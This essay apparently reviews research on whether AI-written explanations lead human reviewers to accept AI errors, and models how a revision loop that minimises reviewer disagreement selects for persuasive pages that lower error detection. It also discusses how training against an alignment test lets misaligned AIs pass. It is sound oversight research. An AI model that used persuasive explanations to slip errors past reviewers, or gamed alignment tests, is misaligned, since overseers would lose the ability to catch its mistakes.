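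Danry and colleagues also found that people who saw explanations of wrong verdicts revised their own ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points more than people who saw explanations of right ones. This comparison was not preregistered, and some of the difference may arise because ratings had more room to move toward a wrong verdict than toward a right one. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. This is less of a problem for the table's figures on true headlines. People who saw a right verdict without an explanation gave an average rating of 3.62, so explanations could have raised ratings much further than they did.

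Wrong explanations were sometimes less convincing when they were logically invalid, meaning that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the statements were true, as in "all existing tests pass, so no customer can be charged twice". When the AI called a false headline true, participants believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid. When the AI called a true headline false, invalid logic made no clear difference. People who did well on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no better protected against wrong explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after a wrong explanation.

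The effect of explanations did not clearly extend to trivia. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), combined the headline ratings with those of a second group, who judged trivia, for a total of 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings. In the trivia group, explanations added almost nothing to the effect of a wrong verdict on false statements, and nothing statistically significant for true ones. At least one trivia item also seems to be mislabeled. The study treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

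### More persuasive wording, same accuracy

Persuasive wording did not reduce accuracy in the most direct test of it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation. The others saw one that the researchers had asked the model to write neutrally, persuasively, or in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style".

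Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as persuasion increased. The link between people's confidence and their accuracy didn't change noticeably either. People followed the AI most often with the neutral explanation, significantly more than with the prediction alone. This increase mostly disappeared with the propaganda style, whereas the researchers had expected people to follow the AI more often as the wording became more persuasive.

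This counts against the simple worry that stronger rhetoric steadily makes reviewers worse. The propaganda explanations may just have been too obvious. One supported an income estimate by calling a woman with a management job "a beacon of success and prosperity in the land of opportunity". A team tuning on disagreement would have dropped the propaganda version, because people disagreed with the AI more often when they saw it than when they saw the neutral one.

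The team would have kept the neutral explanation. It was the most persuasive version in the experiment, measured by acceptance, although its prompt asked only for an explanation. Marusich and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. People who were given explanations also followed wrong predictions more often, which accounted for much of the overall increase in acceptance.

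Accuracy can stay the same even when people follow an AI's predictions more often. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and a new page leads people to follow its right predictions 3 percentage points more often and its wrong ones 7 points more often. Accuracy rises by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and falls by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, so it doesn't change overall, but people now accept more of the AI's errors and wrongly reject fewer of its correct predictions.

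The breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Fewer people beat the AI's own accuracy with the two persuasive styles (about 23%) than with the neutral explanation or none (about 31%), but this is also weaker evidence because the difference wasn't statistically significant. The set-up may also have protected participants in two ways that don't apply to the reviewer of the payment code. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which gave them 20 chances to notice that the AI was often wrong, and all the relevant facts were in the table in front of them.

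### Selecting for persuasion

Marusich and colleagues asked a model to be persuasive, whereas a revision loop produces persuasive output by selection. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Two of the experiments used selection. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

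With openly available models, this selection moved opinions by an additional 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The gain in persuasion averaged only 0.63 points for leading commercial models. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made their claims 4.89 points more accurate but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

The most effective instruction told the models to use facts and evidence, and made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. With this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that 29.7% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training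 and instructions, compared with 16.0% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Persuasiveness was associated with the number of claims, and models that made many claims got more wrong. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product. This fits the idea of a hidden pressure quite well, since a process can make explanations less accurate without any person or machine favouring falsehood.

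These experiments are limited evidence about review pages. The participants were forming political opinions, which can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so the experiments can't show whether people judged better or worse. Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, and many review pages are more like the fixed message.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions with right answers. A judge who had not read a story chose between two answers to a question about it, with help from an AI adviser that had the full text. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. To make the adviser more persuasive, the researchers generated several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most convincing.

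As this selection became stronger, judges became less accurate, because it helped advisers arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. When two advisers argued for opposite answers, stronger selection instead helped the one arguing for the right answer more, and judges became more accurate. The judges in these comparisons were themselves language models, but people were also more accurate with two opposing advisers (88%) than with one (78%).

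This partly answers the objection that the most convincing explanation of good code is usually an honest one. Honesty seems to have an advantage when someone can challenge a dishonest explanation. A page that presents only the agent's case for its own code is more like the single adviser. The comparison is imperfect, since the coding agent is right well over half the time and nobody tells it to defend a bad change.

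### How persuasive versions would arise

The third premise is that convincing presentations lower disagreement and that teams will try them. The first part holds for only some presentations. Neutral reasons increased agreement with the AI in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, but propaganda had little effect. Explanations made wrong verdicts about headlines more believable, but had no clear effect for trivia. However, the revision loop needs only a few candidates that increase agreement, because it discards the rest.

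These experiments give only indirect evidence of what teams try, because researchers chose every version. But the changes that increased acceptance were mostly ordinary, such as giving reasons and adding supporting facts. A designer trying to make the payment explanation clearer might do both, and might also fix any sentence whose conclusion doesn't follow. Danry and colleagues' results suggest that fixing such sentences could also make explanations of wrong outputs more believable, if it improves the wording of the argument without anyone rechecking the code.

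## When explanations lead people to accept errors

An explanation might help a reviewer notice that an AI's answer is wrong, or it might make the reviewer more likely to accept the error. Researchers can test this by showing one group the AI's answers alone and another group the same answers with explanations, then counting how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy can hide the difference, as it did in Marusich and colleagues' experiment.

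Several experiments since 2020 have found that explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, but a few have found that explanations help people catch errors. The result seems to depend largely on whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate on its own than the people it was helping. Anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores. So they chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

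Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's verdict. For the LSAT questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% with highlighting as well. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

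For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, people corrected the AI's mistakes somewhat more often when they saw the highlighting. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to discount the AI. Even without an explanation, people may have suspected some errors because of the confidence score, which complicates the comparison.

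The LSAT result looks different with a newer model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was wrong on four of them. One group saw expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study, and another saw ChatGPT-5's own explanations.

| What people saw | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
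|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct an answer, people had to reject it and choose the right option, so this measure is stricter than the detection rate. The AI's own explanations helped with both right and wrong answers, as good explanations should. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant, but the evidence on corrections is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistics for both, and one set may be a misprint. Even in the best group, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

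The same researchers found a less favourable pattern with visual puzzles, in which 100 students worked out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Students who saw written explanations followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest correction rate of any group with AI help. Those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. Cohen, Feng and Bloch had concluded in an earlier abstract that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from AI errors on such puzzles.

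That wording was too strong. The differences in correction rates were not statistically significant (p = .055), and the claim no longer appears in the current version of the paper. The groups also saw answers from different AI systems. A language model wrote the explanations, while a program built for these puzzles supplied the probabilities, so one system's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.

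A smaller experiment with 27 students avoids that problem by showing each person the answer first and the explanation afterwards. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation, so the explanations had no measurable effect on accuracy in those cases.

### Productive overrides

Unlike people solving puzzles with definite answers, many reviewers have to make judgements under uncertainty. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied 228 people who made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real submissions to a health innovation challenge. Some worked without AI, some saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

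People with AI help were 19% more likely to decide in line with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it. But adding rationales to the recommendations made people comply more without improving their decisions. People were more likely to go along with a rationale that was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

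A 2026 version of the study calls it a "productive override" when a person correctly recognises that a recommendation is wrong and doesn't follow it. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that this version concludes that rationales suppress productive overrides "by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". In this setting, accepting the AI's error meant turning down a good idea, and people with rationales rejected more ideas that an expert panel thought should advance.

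The term is useful because it separates overrides that correct an error from those that reject good advice, which a disagreement rate counts together.

The result warrants caution for two reasons. The experts' verdict on an early-stage idea is itself a judgement, so some of the AI's "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), an earlier write-up of the same experiment, also gave a more favourable account, reporting that people who engaged more closely with the AI on objective criteria overrode it more often, especially when it gave reasons. Rationales may therefore help people who examine them but mislead people who rely on them instead of examining the idea.

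### Convincingly wrong explanations

Fact-checking shows how much it can matter whether an explanation is right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that others had written to be hard to verify. One group saw ChatGPT's explanations, which included its verdict and reached the right conclusion for 78% of the claims. Other groups saw the claim alone, Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or the passages together with the explanation.

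| What people saw | People's accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Explanations and passages led to almost the same overall accuracy, 74% and 73%, but people took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. A team that looked only at speed and overall accuracy would choose the explanations, but its reviewers would then do worse than people with no help on the claims ChatGPT got wrong.

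Nobody saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the reasons. People might have followed a bare "true" or "false" almost as often.

Arguments for both sides helped people resist wrong verdicts but made them worse at recognising right ones. Based on the figures in the table, people's answers would differ from ChatGPT's verdict on about 18% of claims with the one-sided explanation and 33% with both sides. Their accuracy would be about six percentage points lower with both sides, because ChatGPT was usually right. A team tuning to reduce disagreement or to raise accuracy would therefore drop the two-sided version, even though people using it would accept about 10 wrong verdicts per 100 claims instead of 14.

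*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) again found that explanations made people rely more on AI answers, including wrong ones. However, clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Similarly, when Si and colleagues' participants saw only an explanation and still rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason they gave (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself.

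Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include a group that saw only the AI's answer. They gave 125 high school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen so that most people couldn't work out the answers themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Some also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering) or a summary of it. Others saw an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

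The rates for wrong answers below follow from the paper's other figures.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Disagreement rate | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 42.7% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 41.5% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 35.5% | 60.4% |
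| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 42.7% | 60.4% |

The version that shows only an argument for the answer has the lowest disagreement rate, so the revision loop would keep it, although people accepted more wrong answers with it than with any other version. Showing the answer alone and showing arguments on both sides have the same disagreement rate, although people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they saw both arguments. A team watching the rate would see no reason to add the argument against the answer.

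Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures suggest the other explanations may have helped too. The full trace led to the same accuracy as the two-sided version, and the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 5. With 25 people in each group, small differences like these could easily be due to chance. The figures also depend on the AI being wrong half the time, which would be a very poor record for a coding agent.

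### Making people decide first

If people accept wrong answers because an explanation saves them from thinking, a tool could require them to think before it shows the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One asked people to decide before seeing the AI's advice, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button.

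The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation straight away identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27%. People without AI help were right 49% of the time on the same pictures, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

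Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 56% with ordinary explanations and 57% with forcing. Since people did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The experiment shows that forcing reduced the damage from wrong advice, but it can't show whether the explanations had caused that damage, because no group saw the AI's advice without an explanation.

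Later work suggests why deciding first is only a partial remedy. In the 27-person puzzle experiment described above, everyone chose an answer before seeing the AI's. When the two answers differed, people with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest confidence. Deciding first may therefore help people resist the AI's answer, but this is useful only if their own answer is better. Palod and colleagues similarly describe a 2025 comparison in which several interventions reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance.

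Before reading the agent's explanation of the payment code, a reviewer might list the ways a retry could go wrong. This would help a reviewer who knows that banks' replies can get lost, but one who doesn't would spend extra time and still miss the double charge.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice about effort. People weigh the effort of doing the task themselves or checking the AI's answer against the much smaller effort of accepting it. On this account, earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage might have to read the passage anyway to know whether the explanation was right.

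The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without an explanation. As the mazes got harder, explanations reduced overreliance, because checking an explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for being right.

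A simple inequality captures the idea. A reviewer will check an output when

p·q·L > k

where p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is what accepting the error would cost the reviewer, and k is the cost of checking. Anything that lowers p discourages checking, and anything that lowers k encourages it.

Suppose tracing the payment code takes 30 minutes and has an 80% chance of revealing the double charge. Approving a faulty change would create 300 minutes of repair work for the reviewer. If the reviewer thinks 15% of changes are wrong, checking saves an average of 0.15 × 0.8 × 300 = 36 minutes of repair work. The reviewer therefore checks, because 36 minutes is more than the 30 minutes tracing takes.

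Now the team adds a smooth, confident explanation, and the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error drops to 5%. Checking seems to save only 12 minutes, so the reviewer skips it and approves the change. The code is wrong just as often as before, but disagreement has fallen because the explanation made the reviewer less wary.

Suppose the team instead adds a two-minute test that simulates a lost reply from the bank and has the same 80% chance of revealing the error. Checking is then worthwhile even for the reviewer who thinks only 5% of changes are wrong, because the expected saving of twelve minutes is still more than the two minutes the test takes. The reviewer will reject more of the faulty changes and have better reason to approve the good ones. Because most changes are good, disagreement may well fall in this case too.

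L is the reviewer's loss from an accepted error, not the customers'. An error that costs customers thousands of pounds may have little effect on a reviewer who never hears about it. As the AI improves, p falls and checking becomes less worthwhile. To justify a 30-minute check, the reviewer must stand to lose at least 250 minutes from an accepted error if 15% of changes are wrong, but more than 31 hours if 2% are. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research with a similar conclusion, that keeping people checking consistently requires sharply higher pay as AI becomes more reliable.

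This is the best-supported explanation of why results differ, mainly because Vasconcelos and colleagues directly changed the effort and rewards involved, and overreliance changed as a result. Other evidence is less direct. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised that many participants in their study of AI decision support, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, spent little time on the explanations. Clickable sources make an answer easier to check, and they reduced reliance on wrong answers. The contrast between logic questions and visual puzzles also fits, because a reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This is weak evidence, though, because the two experiments also used different models and the explanations differed in quality.

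Concern about hard-to-check outputs predates language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses automation bias, citing a systematic review of "verification complexity," work from 2000 on accountability, and work from 2010 on attention. Accountability raises L in the inequality, and distraction raises k.

The cost account probably doesn't explain everything. Palod and colleagues' participants could hardly check the answers, yet explanations still seemed to help them a little in telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because they noticed cues such as muddled reasoning. The account also assumes that people have some idea of what a check would reveal. A reviewer who has never heard of lost replies may think that reading the explanation counts as checking.

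### What people's ratings miss

Asking reviewers which page they prefer, or how much they trust it, would have been a misleading alternative to the disagreement rate in several of these experiments. In the beer review task run by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people who saw expert explanations that also presented the other side when the AI was unsure agreed that the AI's assistance had been useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. The gap was larger for book reviews and LSAT questions, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

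Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when its advice was wrong. Higher trust was also associated with more overreliance when people were choosing which ingredient to remove, but not with more reliance on correct advice. A team that chose pages by how much people trusted the AI would therefore have risked choosing pages that led people to accept its errors.

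People's confidence can also be a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 27-person puzzle experiment, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% without raising confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but accuracy stayed at about 49%. In Si and colleagues' study, participants' average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgements were wrong.

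People can also undervalue something that helps them. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants rated reasoning traces and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, but people with full traces were as accurate as any other group.

Cohen and colleagues' earlier abstract called trust, confidence and perceived clarity "poor predictors" of how well people and AI perform together, but their full results are more mixed. On the LSAT questions, people rated the AI's explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and were also most accurate with them. But they trusted the predicted probabilities slightly more than the expert explanations (4.00 against 3.80 out of 5), even though they scored 47.0% with the probabilities and 55.5% with the expert explanations. A team therefore can't tell from good ratings alone whether people are performing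 well.

Reading time is not a much better guide to accuracy. Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.099), and people spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people took the longest to decide after reading the propaganda-style explanations, but the extra time didn't make them more accurate. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on the payment explanation may be working through the retry logic or just trying to understand the wording.

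### Changes that help and changes that lull

The experiments and the cost account suggest what different changes to a review page would do. These are predictions, since most participants were students or online workers doing short tasks.

| Change to the page | Likely effect on judgement | Likely effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the evidence behind a claim | People accept more right outputs and fewer wrong ones | Falls if most outputs are right |
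| A quick test of a likely failure | The same | Falls if most outputs are right |
| Reasons that readers can check step by step | The same, at least on some tasks | Falls if most outputs are right |
| A one-sided case that readers can't check | People accept more outputs of both kinds | Falls |
| Better wording that removes contradictions without fixing their cause | People lose a warning of errors | Falls |
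| Arguments for and against the output | People accept fewer wrong outputs, and sometimes fewer right ones | Stays the same or rises |
| Asking reviewers to decide first | People accept fewer wrong outputs, and perhaps fewer right ones | Probably rises |

The first three changes lower disagreement mainly by helping people recognise good work, and the next two mainly by making them less alert to errors. The revision loop would keep all five and drop the last two, although either of those two might be worth keeping for payment code, where approving an error does far more harm than sending back a good change.

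Probabilities are hard to place in the table because their value depends on the model. On the visual puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options, which could show people that it was unsure. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Adding "98% likely to be correct" to the payment explanation would help only if changes with that label were right more often than others.

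Choosing explanations by trial and selection isn't harmful in itself. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm chose which AI-written analyses to show people who were predicting incomes or whether someone would reoffend. The selected analyses made people more accurate and helped them rely on the AI more appropriately. The algorithm set a target decision for each case and chose analyses to nudge people towards it, even when this steered them away from the AI's recommendation. A loop that counts rejections, by contrast, always nudges people towards the recommendation.

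## How strongly a revision loop selects

The argument's fourth premise is that the selection is strong enough to matter. Whether it is depends on how many versions a team tries, how much they differ, how precisely the team can measure the differences, and how often it repeats the process. A team that compares two page designs a year probably can't do much damage by keeping the more persuasive one.

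### Keeping the best of several versions

Suppose the team tries k new versions of the review page and keeps the one with the largest measured fall in disagreement. For any version, that fall has three parts:

X = F + L + N

F is the part that comes from fewer mistaken objections, L is the part that comes from lost detection, and N is noise from which reviewers and code changes the version happened to get. All three are in percentage points of the disagreement rate. Any of them can be negative; for example, L is negative for a page that helps reviewers catch more errors.

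Assume that the three parts are independent, follow normal curves and average zero. The designers' ideas then do nothing on average, and nobody is aiming at persuasion. The standard deviation of X is

σ = √(σ_F² + σ_L² + σ_N²)

The best of k random draws from a normal distribution is on average m_k standard deviations above the mean, where m_k is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The measured fall in disagreement for the best of k versions therefore averages m_k·σ.

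Some of that fall is lost detection. Among versions with the same measured fall X, the average value of L is X·σ_L²/σ², because a part that varies a lot is more likely to be the reason for an unusually good score. Putting the two results together gives

expected lost detection in the winner = m_k·σ_L²/σ

The same formula works for F and N, so each part contributes in proportion to its variance. If L's standard deviation is half of F's, L contributes a quarter as much.

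Animal breeders use a version of this formula to predict how much of a chosen parent's advantage will show up in its offspring. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply it to language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. Hu and Tang used 600 separate questions to measure how much of the winner's lead over the other versions was real. The formula's predictions of that share were off by 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the loop picked the winner using only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of its lead was real, depending on the model and task.

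### Ten rounds of five versions

Suppose each of the three parts has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the team tries five versions a round for ten rounds. Each round starts from the last winner, and the new versions vary as much as the old ones. The total standard deviation is √(3 × 0.3²) = 0.52 points, so each round's winner lowers the measured disagreement rate by an average of 1.16 × 0.52 = 0.60 points. A third of this is lost detection, which lowers the rate by 0.20 points a round, or about 2 points over ten rounds.

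If only 15% of outputs are wrong, even an effect this small requires the detection rate to drop by 2.0 / 0.15 = 13 points. Reviewers who caught 60% of errors with the original page now catch about 47%, although their mistaken-objection rate has improved from 10% to 7.6%.

The disagreement rate has fallen from 17.5% to 13.5%. Per 100 outputs, reviewers now accept 8 errors, up from 6, and reject 6.5 good outputs, down from 8.5. These changes cancel out, so 85.5% of verdicts are still correct, and a team that checked accuracy would not detect a problem.

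Each round lowers detection by about 1.3 points, too little to alarm anyone. But these losses add up across rounds, while extra versions within a round have less and less effect. The team tried only 50 versions in total. To get the same measured fall in detection from a single choice, it would have had to pick the best of about 5,000 finished pages, each containing ten rounds' worth of changes.

The 0.3-point figure is an assumption, but design changes can have effects of that size. *Test & Roll* (2018) uses data from 2,101 website A/B tests, which randomly assign visitors to different versions of a page. The effects ranged from −10 to +16 percentage points, with a mean of 0.5 and a median of 0.1. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), programmers accepted 4.9% of an AI's code suggestions when they appeared immediately, 15.4% when the tool waited for a fixed time, and 18.6% when the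 delay adapted to the programmer. The study compared successive phases of a deployment, so other things may also have changed, and it doesn't show whether programmers accepted more bad code.

The balance between L and F seems more doubtful. With 15% of outputs wrong, a standard deviation of 0.3 points in L means that detection varies between versions by about 2 points, while the same figure for F means that mistaken objections vary by only 0.35 points. Some edits do work this way. A caveat about lost bank replies matters mainly to reviewers of code that mishandles them, so cutting it affects detection much more than mistaken objections. A general change of tone would affect the two more evenly.

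### Changing the assumptions

The table shows what happens to a 60% detection rate under other assumptions. Each row changes only what it mentions.

| Assumption | Fall in disagreement from lost detection | Final detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0 points | 47% |
| F and L have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.6 points | 43% |
| F and L have a correlation of −0.5 | 1.2 points | 52% |
| Three rounds of two versions | 0.3 points | 58% |
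| F and L vary a fifth less each round | 0.7 points | 56% |
| Only 400 reviews of each version | 0.5 points | 56% |
| Detection and mistaken objections vary equally | 0.1 points | 59% |

A positive correlation means versions that reduce mistaken objections also tend to reduce detection. A confident tone could reduce both by making reviewers less likely to reject anything. If the versions differed only in how much doubt reviewers needed before rejecting a change, a real four-point fall in disagreement would lower detection from 60% to about 52%.

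If the correlation is negative, the same changes tend to reduce mistaken objections and improve detection, as a quick test of the lost-reply case would. If this tendency is strong enough, the loop raises the detection rate even though its score penalises caught errors. For example, if L varies half as much as F, the correlation must be below −0.5. The loop is therefore much safer in a team whose designers mostly think of ways to make code easier to check.

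A team can also run out of good ideas. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) reports the industry wisdom that many ideas are big wins on a product that a company hasn't yet optimised, but most have little effect on one that it has. Similarly, Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the setting. If most later changes to a review page raise disagreement, the team will often keep the page it has, and those rounds won't count towards the strength of selection.

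For a small team, noise probably matters most. Keeping its standard deviation to 0.3 points takes about 16,000 reviews of each version, which few teams have. With 400 reviews, the standard deviation is 1.9 points, so the team is mostly choosing versions that scored well by chance. The real fall over ten rounds would be about 1 point, but the measured falls would add up to 23 points, which is impossible because the rate started at 17.5%.

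This gap between a winner's measured and real advantage is called the winner's curse. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that it can also mislead companies about which decision rules worked in past tests. In one of Hu and Tang's settings, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on other questions fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. This happened partly because the loop reused the same 16 questions. So noise protects the detection rate from selection, but it also means the team gets much less improvement than it thinks.

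### When the whole page gets worse

Independent noise alone would not make the page worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considers a score that equals the true value plus independent normal noise, and shows that selecting for a high score still raises the true value, but by less than it raises the score. Lost detection, however, raises the score while damaging the page.

Let w be how many times more harmful an accepted error is than a mistaken objection. Selection reduces mistaken objections in proportion to σ_F² and adds accepted errors in proportion to σ_L². If F and L are independent, the page gets worse overall when

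w·σ_L² > σ_F²

In the original example the variances are equal, so the page gets worse whenever an accepted error is more harmful than a mistaken objection. If designs changed detection and mistaken objections equally, w would have to be above 32 for the page to get worse. It might well be that high for payment code that charges thousands of customers twice, but it wouldn't be for many other AI outputs. So the premise depends a lot on what is being reviewed.

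Normal curves also make extreme versions rare. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), Goodhart's law is very weak when the gap between a measure and its goal follows a normal curve, but the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal when extreme gaps are more common. The relative gains in the website tests were long-tailed, with a few very large ones. If losses in detection are distributed similarly, most edits to a review page would barely affect detection, and the danger would come from an occasional edit that removes the one sentence reviewers needed.

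### Filtering is gentler than training

The strength of selection also depends on the method. RLHF adjusts a model in whatever direction raises the score, so the model can end up exploiting a flawed score in ways no page designer would think of.

The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott explained the difference in 2025. Suppose 10% of the ideas for training an AI produce one that is aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended, and a test of alignment is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If developers throw away every AI that fails and try new ideas until one passes, that AI has a 50% chance of being aligned.

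Suppose they train the AI to pass the test instead. If a small adjustment would get a misaligned AI through, training will probably find it. Nearly every AI then passes, so the chance that an AI that passes is aligned may still be 10%. MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts the offer and the sentence on a poster, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation.

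A revision loop will probably do less harm than training. If designers propose pages without thinking about the disagreement rate, and the team uses the rate only to choose between those pages, a persuasive page can win only when a designer happens to produce one. The model above makes the same assumption and still produces a loss of 13 points, but only under conditions that favour selection.

But MacDermott's 50% depends on the test, and he concedes that filtering achieves little when good candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned and an aligned AI is only twice as likely to pass, filtering raises the chance to 2%. A falling disagreement rate may be an even weaker test. Suppose 10% of new pages help reviewers judge better. If 90% of these and 60% of the other pages lower disagreement, only 14% of the pages that pass are helpful. Some helpful pages raise disagreement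 because reviewers catch more errors. If only 40% of helpful pages pass, the share drops to 7%, below the 10% the team would expect from choosing at random.

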